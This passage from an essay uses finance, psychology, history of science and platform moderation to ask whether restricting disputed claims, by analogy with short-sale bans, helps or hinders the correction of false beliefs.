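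Companies often respond by attacking the short sellers. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* followed 266 companies that had threatened short sellers, taken action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the next year their shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, so on average the shares were overpriced when the companies fought back. BaFin therefore seems to have taken more reassurance from Wirecard's complaints than it should have.

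### False attacks under invented names

The short sellers in Ljungqvist and Qian's study had reputations to protect. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) studied attacks by writers who had none. He collected 2,900 negative articles about medium-sized and large companies from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis. Pseudonymous authors wrote 1,720 of them between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the pseudonymous articles and then sharply recovered, and Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion.

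One article by an author called SkyTides accused the medical device company Insulet of paying off a whistleblower. The only evidence was that the company had apparently settled a lawsuit with a former employee and a court had sealed some of the documents. Insulet's shares fell about 7% in two days, then rose above their original price within the week. Someone had bet heavily on a fall by buying put options the day before publication. Mitts found a similar pattern of options trading across the sample. He can't prove that the authors were the buyers, but very few other people could have known that an article was coming.

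To explain why investors keep believing such articles, Mitts uses a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. Suppose a share will be worth $1 or nothing with equal probability. An author investigates and gets the answer right 90% of the time. Investors think there is an 80% chance that she is honest, and that if she isn't, she will report the opposite of what she found. Her report is then correct with probability

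0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

so when she publishes bad news, the price drops from 50 cents to 26. If she is lying, she knows the share is worth 90 cents on average and can buy it for 26. When the share turns out to be worth $1, investors lower the chance that she is honest from 80% to 31%, and she can't profitably repeat the trick. But if she starts again under a new name, investors who can't connect the two names go back to 80%.

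Mitts disclosed that he consults on lawsuits and regulation concerning such attacks. His most detailed critic, Carson Block, has a larger stake because he runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters. In *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), Block argues that Mitts's own data show that investors mostly considered the articles correct.

A price recovery also doesn't prove that an accusation was false. Wirecard's shares recovered after critics using the invented name Zatarra attacked it in 2016, yet the company really was fraudulent. Mitts's case is stronger than a simple count of recoveries because he measures them over a few days and combines them with the options trading. Still, punishing everyone who attacks a company anonymously would have protected Wirecard as well as Insulet.

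### Dissent in groups

Most critics of factual claims don't trade shares, so research on how groups reason may be a better guide to their value. Psychologists have found that a person who disagrees can improve other people's thinking even without persuading them.

In *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions* (1987), Charlan Nemeth and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap". Most people first notice "NOW". The researchers told some participants that one other person in their group of four had first seen "WON", reading backwards, and told others that three people had. Participants then listed all the words they could make from further strings. Those who had heard of a single dissenter found more words, because they read the letters forwards, backwards and in mixed order, while those who had heard of a majority mostly copied its backward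 method.

Dissent seems to help a group more when it is sincere. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really disagreed with people assigned to argue the other side. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas in the rest of the group. An essay that a chatbot writes for a curious user may therefore do less good than an argument from someone who believes it. But a sincere critic can use a chatbot to write up her own doubts, and a refusal then holds back the more valuable kind of dissent.

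Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that people are good at finding arguments for their own side and spotting flaws in other people's, but bad at criticising their own. Someone reasoning alone tends to collect support for her first guess. When people who disagree argue with each other, the same bias leads them to divide the work, with each side looking for evidence the other has neglected.

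In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9% of people working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups.

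This puzzle is an unusually favourable case because it has a short proof that most people accept once they hear it. There is no such proof of where COVID-19 came from, and a confident speaker can win an argument without being right. Mercier and Sperber also warn that discussion among people who already agree can make them more extreme, because everyone gives arguments for the same side. Blocking one side of a dispute could push a group towards that situation.

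The dissenters in these experiments gained nothing by being believed. The results support allowing disagreement in general, but they don't show that people who profit from doubt improve anyone's reasoning.

### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is criticism produced to delay acceptance of a well-supported claim. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded when research in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies hired a public relations firm, published a statement in hundreds of newspapers questioning the evidence, and set up a committee to fund research. Much of this research was real science on other possible causes of disease, which helped the companies argue that the question was still open. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

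A few people took part in more than one of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, oversaw a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which challenged the evidence for human-caused climate change.

Critics may say things in public that differ from what they know. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared forecasts made by the oil company's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the method, 63 to 83% of the forecasts were accurate, while the company publicly emphasised how uncertain climate models were. A short seller, by contrast, would not normally bet against a share they privately expected to rise.

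The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to define when dissent harms research in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They give four conditions that are sufficient when they all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- It accepts greater risks to the public in order to reduce risks to producers.
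- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Research denying that cigarettes cause cancer could easily meet all four. The harm to science comes from researchers having to repeatedly answer the same poor objections or avoiding a subject because they expect attacks.

The second condition is the hardest to apply, because someone has to examine the dissenting work itself. BaFin judged Wirecard's critics by their motives and the timing of their trades, and neither could show whether €1.9 billion was missing. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any criteria can reliably separate harmful from useful dissent. Even if Biddle and Leuschner's criteria work, showing that some dissent is harmful doesn't by itself justify blocking it, since the block may also stop critics who are right.

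### How true results can mislead

Fact-checking each statement would not stop manufactured doubt, because a misleading case can consist entirely of true results. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner model this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In the model, scientists test whether a new action works better than an old one and share all their results. Policymakers see some of these results, but a propagandist also sends them only the genuine results that make the new action look worse. The policymakers can become confident of the wrong conclusion even though the scientists usually reach the right one.

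For example, suppose a new drug helps 60% of patients and the existing drug helps 50%. A rival company pays for 100 honest studies of 10 patients each. In about 17 of them, the new drug will by chance help four patients or fewer, which makes it look worse than the old one, and the company publishes only those. If it had put the same 1,000 patients into ten studies of 100, there would be an 84% chance that none of them made the new drug look worse. Small studies therefore give a propagandist many more misleading results to publish.

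Suppose a reader knows that the new drug helps either 60% or 40% of patients and is 90% sure that it is 60%. A study in which it helps four out of ten is 2.25 times as likely if the true figure is 40%. After three such studies, she should be only 44% sure that the figure is 60%, if she assumes the studies are a fair sample. A reader who knew how the company chose its studies would hardly change her mind. The first reader could also correct her error by reading all 100 studies.

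In another version of the model, the propagandist doesn't have to pay for studies. He searches the independent scientists' results and publicises the misleading ones, as tobacco companies also did.

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe a slower process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Honest scientists use different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the scientists who use those methods, so they can publish more and attract imitators. Over time the field leans towards the company's view, although nobody has lied or changed a result to please it. Their main example is drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many studies measured heart rhythm, which the drugs improved. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

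In that case, industry money produced too much confidence in a claim, and the field needed more critics. Restricting critics because some have financial motives does nothing about the people who profit from the original claim. Wirecard, for example, had more to gain from false statements than any of the short sellers did.

### What a mistaken critic loses

Short sellers lose money when they are wrong and may lose it when they are right too soon. MacKenzie reports that borrowing a share usually costs no more than about 0.3% of its value a year, but the fee can rise above 50% when many people want to sell short, and the lender can demand the share back at any time. Short sellers also risk retaliation. Kun Huang, a researcher for a short seller who specialised in Chinese companies, spent a year in a crowded Chinese prison cell after a closed one-day trial. These costs and risks discourage careless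 accusations and some accurate ones.

A person who wrongly disputes a scientific claim may lose nothing. A researcher can damage her reputation, but an anonymous social media account has little reputation to lose. The tobacco companies eventually faced legal consequences for their campaign, but only after selling cigarettes for more than 40 years after the evidence of harm became strong. They agreed to large settlements with state governments in the 1990s, and an American judge found in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades.

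The difference is smaller for short sellers like the ones Mitts describes. A short seller's profit depends on the share price when she buys the share back, not on whether her accusation is true, so she can make money from a false report if it frightens other investors for three days. The risk of losing money deters her from making false accusations mainly when she has to hold her position until the truth comes out. She couldn't profit this way from a bet that pays only when someone settles the question.

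### Betting on factual claims

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that people who disagree about a scientific question should be able to bet on the answer, so that anyone with better information could profit. A bank would sell a pair of coupons for $1, one paying $1 if the claim turns out to be true and the other paying $1 if it turns out to be false. The buyer could keep one coupon and sell the other.

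The second coupon is the "No" side of a modern prediction market. If "Yes" trades at 80 cents, a doubter can buy "No" for about 20 cents and receive $1 if the claim is false. She doesn't have to borrow anything and can't lose more than she paid. A prediction market therefore includes the bet that a short-sale ban would prohibit, and it would resemble a stock market under such a ban only if someone stopped people from buying "No".

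Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested these markets in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*. Before the results were known, psychologists traded on whether 41 published psychology studies would replicate, meaning that a new team would repeat the study and get a similar result. The final price was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases. Many researchers evidently had a fair idea of which findings were weak, although there was little sign of it in the published literature.

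It is less clear that betting made the difference. *Predicting Replicability* (2021), by Michael Gordon and colleagues, combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, and surveys that asked the participants what they expected were right 71% of the time. The organisers had given the traders their stakes, so nobody risked much of their own money. Betting might have had a stronger effect if they had risked more.

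Allowing people to bet against a claim also doesn't guarantee that enough of them will do so to prevent overconfidence. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments. Traders expected 75% to replicate on average, but only 61% did. With so few experiments, the gap could be partly due to chance.

Replication is also an easy subject for a market because the result comes within months and everyone agrees beforehand on what will count as success. Many contested claims have neither advantage. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true but "Yes" trades at 10 cents. A doubter can buy "No" for 90 cents and expect a profit of 5 cents. If the question will take ten years to settle, she would earn more from a savings account, so the price of "Yes" may stay too high.

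A company could also treat losing bets as advertising. If doubt about the dangers of smoking is worth a billion dollars in cigarette sales, it could lose $10 million keeping a market price misleading and still profit. Such bets attract informed traders who profit by correcting the price. *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, reports a laboratory experiment in which traders with a reason to distort prices failed to make them less accurate. But the other traders knew that manipulation was likely, and the stakes were far smaller than a billion dollars.

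Individual wagers can show who will risk money on a public position. The climate scientist James Annan offered bets on global warming to several sceptics, and most declined. In 2005, two Russian solar physicists accepted a $10,000 bet that 2012 to 2017 would be cooler than 1998 to 2003, and they lost. Declining a bet doesn't prove insincerity, since people may dislike gambling or disagree about the odds.

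People who bet on questions that no measurement will soon settle have to rely on judges. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a group that estimates the probability of disputed claims, thought COVID-19 had probably leaked from a laboratory. He and Peter Miller, who thought it had spread naturally from animals, each staked $100,000 on a long public debate. In 2024 the two judges both decided for Miller. Wilf lost the money but still thought a laboratory leak was more likely.

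## How often were suppressed hypotheses right?

Facebook was removing posts that argued a version of Saar Wilf's position three years before he lost his bet. People who oppose restrictions on disputed claims often cite those removals, along with older cases in which an outsider turned out to be right. Their examples usually mix three situations. The first is a ban, in which someone who controls a forum or a profession removes a claim or punishes people for making it. The second is ridicule or a lack of funding, which leaves people free to argue for a claim but makes it harder to do so. The third is rejection by scientists who examined the claim and found that the evidence they had pointed the other way.

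Only an outright ban on a hypothesis works like a short-sale ban. Ridicule is more like a high fee for borrowing shares, which discourages some doubters but not all. If scientists have heard an argument and found it weak, there is no restriction to lift. The scientists may still be wrong, but they need better evidence to change their minds.

### What Facebook's rule covered

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It announced the change in an update to a company blog post, Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020). The update also banned the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had studied for two decades, whereas the origin of COVID-19 was still an open question. Facebook dropped the rule about man-made origins on 26 May, after 107 days.

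The wording didn't obviously cover accidents. If a researcher caught a natural virus while sampling bats and carried it back to Wuhan, the virus would not be man-made. By the time the Oversight Board published *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), the policy also let users speculate, ask questions or express uncertainty.

Facebook's employees seem to have understood the rule more broadly. In a June 2021 email, one of them told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the company had been removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory". The email appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican-led staff. The Associated Press (2021) described the banned claim more narrowly, as one about a virus created in a Chinese laboratory. The rule probably caught some posts about laboratory accidents, but Meta, Facebook's parent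 company, has not published how many.

### Why the rule came and went

Meta removed a health claim only during a public health emergency, and only if health authorities called the claim false and thought it could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. The origins rule fits the last condition poorly. Meta (2022) listed the kinds of false claims that health experts had warned it about. They concerned cures, treatment, prevention, access to care, and where or how severely a disease was spreading, but not where a virus first came from.

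Believing that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would be very unlikely to make someone catch it. The belief could feed hostility, and one advocacy group told the Oversight Board that people were scapegoating Asian Americans for the virus, but blaming an animal market in Wuhan could feed the same hostility.

The internal emails suggest another reason for the rule. When Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, asked in July 2021 why the company had removed the claim, his team replied that it had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and added, "We shouldn't have done it." The House Judiciary Committee staff, who chose which emails to quote, wanted to show that the Biden White House had coerced technology companies. But they describe the origins rule as pre-emptive and say Facebook later realised that the White House cared mainly about vaccines.

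Facebook cited "ongoing investigations" into the origin of COVID-19 when it stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made. Morris (2021) reported in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* that President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to investigate the origin that same week, after 18 scientists had called for a closer look. There was no new proof, and the science writer Adam Rogers, quoted in the journalism review CJR, wrote in 2021 that the evidence had not changed since the spring of 2020.

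So the main change was in who was willing to call the question open. This resembles Timur Kuran's account of protest, in which each person waits for others to go first. But Facebook's rule can't have been the only thing holding people back, and it didn't stop the 18 scientists from publishing their letter in *Science* while the rule was in force.

### The origins debate in 2026

The origin of the virus is still unsettled. A group of 27 experts appointed by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests it spread from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety conditions in the city's laboratories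 (WHO, 2025). Twenty-three of the group's members later wrote in *Nature* that there can be no certainty without more data, in a comment excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

The group also found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory, according to a commentary republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The virologists who wrote it have argued for a natural origin since 2020, so they have a stake in the dispute. Still, if the group is right, the claim that Facebook's rule explicitly named is weaker than the claim of an accident.

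The main evidence for an animal origin comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Two studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around it, and a 2024 study found traces of the virus and of animals that can carry it in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, who worked on these studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). But researchers have never found an infected animal at the market, and sceptics say the analysis depends on incomplete data from the Chinese government. If officials looked for early cases mainly near the market, the cluster would be much less surprising.

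In *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, Weissman (2026) calculates that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. He compares a broad animal-origin hypothesis with a specific research scenario based on earlier work and grant proposals. His evidence includes the type of virus, the city where the outbreak began, the lack of a known animal host and two features of the viral sequence. His result and Worobey's can't both be about right. Each depends on judgements about how likely the observations would be under the rival hypothesis, and there are few comparable outbreaks to check those judgements against.

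Virologists are less divided than the American intelligence agencies, some of which favour a laboratory accident with low to moderate confidence. Outside virology, opinion has moved towards a leak. Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) reported that Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response and used to favour a natural origin, now thinks a leak is more likely. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of the pandemic.

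Facebook therefore treated an open question as settled. That was an error, but the claim doesn't belong on a list of suppressed truths, because nobody has shown that it is true.

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

Other rejected hypotheses did turn out to be right, though governments or companies rarely banned them.

| Hypothesis | Main resistance | Time to correction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
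| COVID-19 spreads through the air | Health authorities rejected it | 2020–2021 | Outbreak studies and pressure from scientists |
| Genes carry heredity (Soviet Union) | State ban | 1948–1965 | A change of leader |
| Bacteria cause most ulcers | Doubts about the evidence | About 1983–1994 | Treatment trials |
| Continents move | Doubts about the evidence, some ridicule | 1912–late 1960s | Measurements of the sea floor |

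On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It thought the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. In a briefing the next day, it noted that an analysis of more than 75,000 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission. But investigators who assume that a disease spreads by droplets may not record other routes, so the lack of reports was weak evidence against airborne spread, much as the critics' silence was weak evidence in the painkiller example.

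In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. The WHO then acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded indoor spaces. It did not clearly use the word "airborne" for ordinary transmission until December 2021, according to Dyani Lewis's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID Is Airborne* (2022).

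Jose-Luis Jimenez and colleagues (2022) traced the resistance to the idea of airborne transmission to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that diseases seldom spread through the air. Later doctors took infection at close range as evidence that droplets spread disease. But airborne particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, as cigarette smoke is near a smoker, so infection at close range fits both explanations.

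The scientists who disagreed with the WHO were able to publish within months. Their difficulty was that the WHO had stated a conclusion as fact before it had good evidence. Facebook later updated its list to match the new consensus. By 2022, Meta was removing claims that COVID-19 could *not* spread through the air, so a user who repeated the WHO's March 2020 message as fact could have had the post removed.

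### The Soviet ban on genetics

The clearest ban, the Soviet Union's ban on genetics, lasted long after the evidence had shown that genetics was right. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes carry heredity and believed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. In August 1948, he told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. From then on, a scientist who defended genetics was opposing the party. Universities stopped teaching the subject, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most famous geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943.

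The historian David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that political leaders backed Lysenko because they were desperate for better harvests and he promised quick results. Joravsky disputed the popular explanation that genetics was suppressed because it contradicted Marxism. In *Stalinist Science* (1997), Nikolai Krementsov put more weight on the early Cold War, when Stalin wanted a Soviet biology to set against a Western one.

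Evidence did not end the ban. Biologists abroad worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and about 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955. He kept his influence because Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, also supported him. Lysenko lost his post as director of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, a few months after Khrushchev fell from power. During the ban, some geneticists found shelter in physics institutes, which the state needed for nuclear weapons.

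This case comes closest to a one-sided restriction, and it most strongly supports the fear that a ban can protect a mistaken belief. But the state controlled jobs, journals and schools, and could imprison people. A geneticist would have kept working if the only obstacle had been a writing assistant that refused to help.

### How doctors accepted the ulcer bacterium

Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two Australians, blamed bacteria for ulcers. Warren, a pathologist, noticed the bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and the two men grew them in a laboratory in 1982. An Australian conference turned down their work in 1983, but *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published their letters the same year and a full paper in 1984. In the popular story, however, doctors believed that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, and they laughed at the two men until one of them drank some of the bacteria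 to prove the claim.

Marshall did drink a culture of the bacteria. He developed an inflamed stomach but not an ulcer, so the experiment did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers. Better evidence came from trials that tested whether killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from returning. In a trial by Enno Hentschel and colleagues (1993), ulcers came back within a year in 8% of the patients who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took a placebo. In February 1994, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

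Kimball Atwood, a physician, argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that the story of persecution is a myth. He wrote that other researchers took up the idea almost immediately and that acceptance grew about as fast as the evidence. There were good reasons for doubt in 1984, because most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, and it might have been growing in stomachs that were already damaged. Ten years is not long for a field that has to run trials and wait to see whether ulcers return.

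An earlier episode in this history is a better example of a missed truth. In 1954, Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported no sign of resident bacteria, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, uses this case to illustrate how a whole field can abandon a correct hypothesis when everyone hears of the same misleading result. This popular account may also be wrong, because Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann (2021) analysed the medical literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers had largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

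### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, and some mocked it, especially in the United States. Geologists took more than 50 years to accept it, and Wegener died long before they did.

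Geologists who rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift as he stated it were right about several of its details. He could not explain what force would push a continent through solid rock, and he thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

Historians disagree about how much these objections mattered. Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), points out that geologists had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, before anyone could explain them. She argues that American geologists distrusted Wegener's method because he seemed to start from a grand theory and look for support. Geologists elsewhere were more open. Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that slow currents of hot rock could carry the continents, and Alexander du Toit in South Africa collected more geological evidence. Henry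 Frankel is more sympathetic to the sceptics in his four-volume *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012). In his account, both sides faced serious difficulties until new data resolved them.

The new data came from magnetism. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and the field reverses from time to time. In 1963, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that stripes of alternating magnetism on the sea floor form as new rock spreads outwards from underwater ridges. Surveys confirmed the pattern, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years. Nobody could have made those measurements in 1912, so more tolerance probably wouldn't have led to proof of continental drift, though it might have brought the idea more supporters.

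### Rejected claims that stayed wrong

Peter Duesberg, a respected American virologist, argued from 1987 that HIV is harmless and that drugs, including the medicines used against HIV, cause AIDS. Researchers tested his claim. Sarah Darby and colleagues (1995) followed British patients with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Among those with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 in patients without HIV but reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–1992 in patients with it. Both groups had received the same kind of treatment for haemophilia, which makes Duesberg's explanation very hard to defend.

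In 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited Duesberg and other dissenters onto an official panel on AIDS. Mbeki defended them in a letter to world leaders, comparing their treatment to the burning of heretics. More than 5,000 scientists signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but Mbeki's government still delayed antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus. A court case eventually forced it to give pregnant women a drug that protects their babies from HIV, and a national treatment programme began in 2004.

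Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. They compared the number of people who received treatment with the number South Africa could feasibly have treated, which they judged partly from neighbouring countries. The estimate may include deaths from delays that had causes other than denial, such as the price of the drugs, but even half as many deaths would be a catastrophe.

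The claimed link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, began with a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues in *The Lancet* in February 1998. The paper described 12 children and had no comparison group. The share of English children who had received the vaccine by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–2004. Measles returned, and an outbreak around Swansea in 2012–2013 had more than 1,000 reported cases.

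Journalist Brian Deer found that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had paid Andrew Wakefield. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, 12 years after publishing it, and Britain's medical regulator removed him from the medical register for misconduct. Large studies had tested the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism long before 2010. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) later ran one of the best studies, which followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine.

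Both claims got plenty of attention. Wakefield published in a famous journal and had the support of several newspapers, and a president listened to Duesberg. Both men presented themselves as victims of a closed-minded establishment, as a correct outsider might. The doubt that tobacco companies manufactured about the harms of smoking also remained wrong, though those companies were wealthy insiders.

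### Why a list of vindicated outsiders gives no rate

Suppose scientists reject 1,000 hypotheses and 20 of them are true. Historians eventually write about all 20, because a vindicated outsider makes a good story. They also write about five of the 980 false ones, which did enough harm to be memorable. A reader who knows only these 25 cases would conclude that rejected hypotheses are right 80% of the time, when the real figure is 2%.

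Most forgotten false claims are dull. For example, someone proposes that a mineral cures arthritis, a few doctors find no effect, and everyone forgets about it. Historians have no reason to record that the doctors were right.

A list of famous cases can also leave out true hypotheses. If a ban or a lack of money ended a line of research for good, nobody knows that it would have succeeded, so the worst mistakes may never appear in the history books. This selection problem means that famous cases can't show how often rejected claims are right, but it doesn't prove that those claims are nearly always wrong.

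Even a complete list would need scoring rules. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how fast. The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory has several versions, in which researchers engineered the virus, grew a natural one, or caught it in a cave. At most one of these is true, so counting each version separately would make dissenters look much worse than counting them all as one claim.

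Combining all kinds of resistance into one rate would also make little sense. When specialists reject a claim after testing it, their judgement is evidence against it, whereas Stalin's approval of Lysenko's report was no evidence about genes. A ban that follows specialists' judgement should suppress fewer true claims than one that follows a politician's, so a low error rate for one kind of ban would not show that another is safe.

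### How often do companies and fact-checkers reverse themselves?

Misinformation rulings are better for estimating a rate because each has a date and a definite verdict. The Oversight Board counted about 80 COVID-19 claims that Meta was removing in 2023. Meta said it had already changed its position on at least two others, one about the origin of the virus and one about its death rate. That gives a reversal rate of roughly 2.4%.

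The true rate of mistakes could be higher, because Meta had never asked health authorities to reconsider the remaining claims. Its public list also had no change log, so outsiders couldn't easily see what it had added or dropped. On the other hand, a reversal doesn't show that the banned claim was true, as the origins rule illustrates. Many of the claims were easy to judge, such as that vaccines make people magnetic, so the error rate for seriously disputed claims must be higher than the average for the whole list.

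Meta has since abandoned the list in much of the world. A June 2023 update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022) announced a more tailored approach. According to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*, the rules stopped applying globally because the international emergency was over. That is not evidence of whether the rules were correct, so a researcher shouldn't count those claims as reversals.

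Meta removed 27 million posts for COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them, or 4.8%, after users appealed. The 4.8% mostly reflects mistakes in applying the rules, so it is a poor measure of how often the removed claims were true. A moderator might restore a joke about vaccines because it was a joke, while still considering the underlying claim false. The figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody reviewed, since Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

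Fact-checkers sometimes withdraw rulings too. In September 2020, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, gave its harshest rating to a claim that COVID-19 was a man-made virus. It removed the ruling from its database in May 2021, saying that scientists now disputed the matter more widely. But there seems to be no published study of how often fact-checkers reverse their rulings, based on a representative sample.

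Researchers have measured whether fact-checkers agree with each other more often than whether they are right. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared two American organisations and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but much less on statements in between. Two fact-checkers who agree can both be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken experts. In early 2020, for example, both could have quoted the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne.

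Medicine offers a model for a better count. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested an established medical practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it. Researchers tend to test the practices they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medical practice as a whole. But unlike a list of famous reversals, the study includes the practices that survived as well as those that failed.

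A similar study of misinformation rulings would start with every claim a platform or fact-checker ruled false in a given period, including forgotten ones. Several years later, specialists who didn't know the original verdicts would judge each claim true, false or still unresolved. They would have to go by the evidence rather than current official positions, which can change for other reasons. In November 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its website to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies still found no link.

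The sample would need to be much larger than Meta's list. Two errors in about 80 claims would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 9% for the true error rate. Eight errors in 400 would narrow that to between 1% and 4%. The researchers would also need enough seriously disputed claims to report them separately. To see whether restrictions delayed correction, they would need a comparison group of similar, unrestricted claims.

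Even identifying the claims that AI systems restrict would be difficult. Most companies' usage policies prohibit misinformation without listing the claims that count, so researchers would first have to test the models.

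## Does restricting a claim change what people believe?

An AI restriction could change how likely a person thinks a claim is. It could also change how long a community takes to abandon a mistaken claim. The comparison with short-sale bans depends mainly on this second effect, because price discovery concerns a whole market.

An article can change its readers' beliefs much more than it changes the average belief in a group. Suppose 1,000 doctors wrongly believe that a drug is safe, and a critical article would lower any reader's credence by 20 percentage points. If only 30 of the doctors read it, average credence falls by 0.6 points. An experiment in which every participant reads the article would find the 20-point drop, but it wouldn't show how long doctors as a group would take to change their minds.

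Many studies of restrictions count posts, shares or website visits, which show how widely an argument spreads but not whether anyone believes it.

### Removing posts and accounts

In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made and extended its ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to vaccines in general. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used a year of posts from before the removals to project what would have happened without them, then compared this with what did happen up to February 2022. They measured engagement as the total number of shares, comments, likes and other reactions.

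| | Posts, compared with projection | Engagement, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −27% (could be chance) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% | +33% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (could be chance) | +9% (could be chance) |

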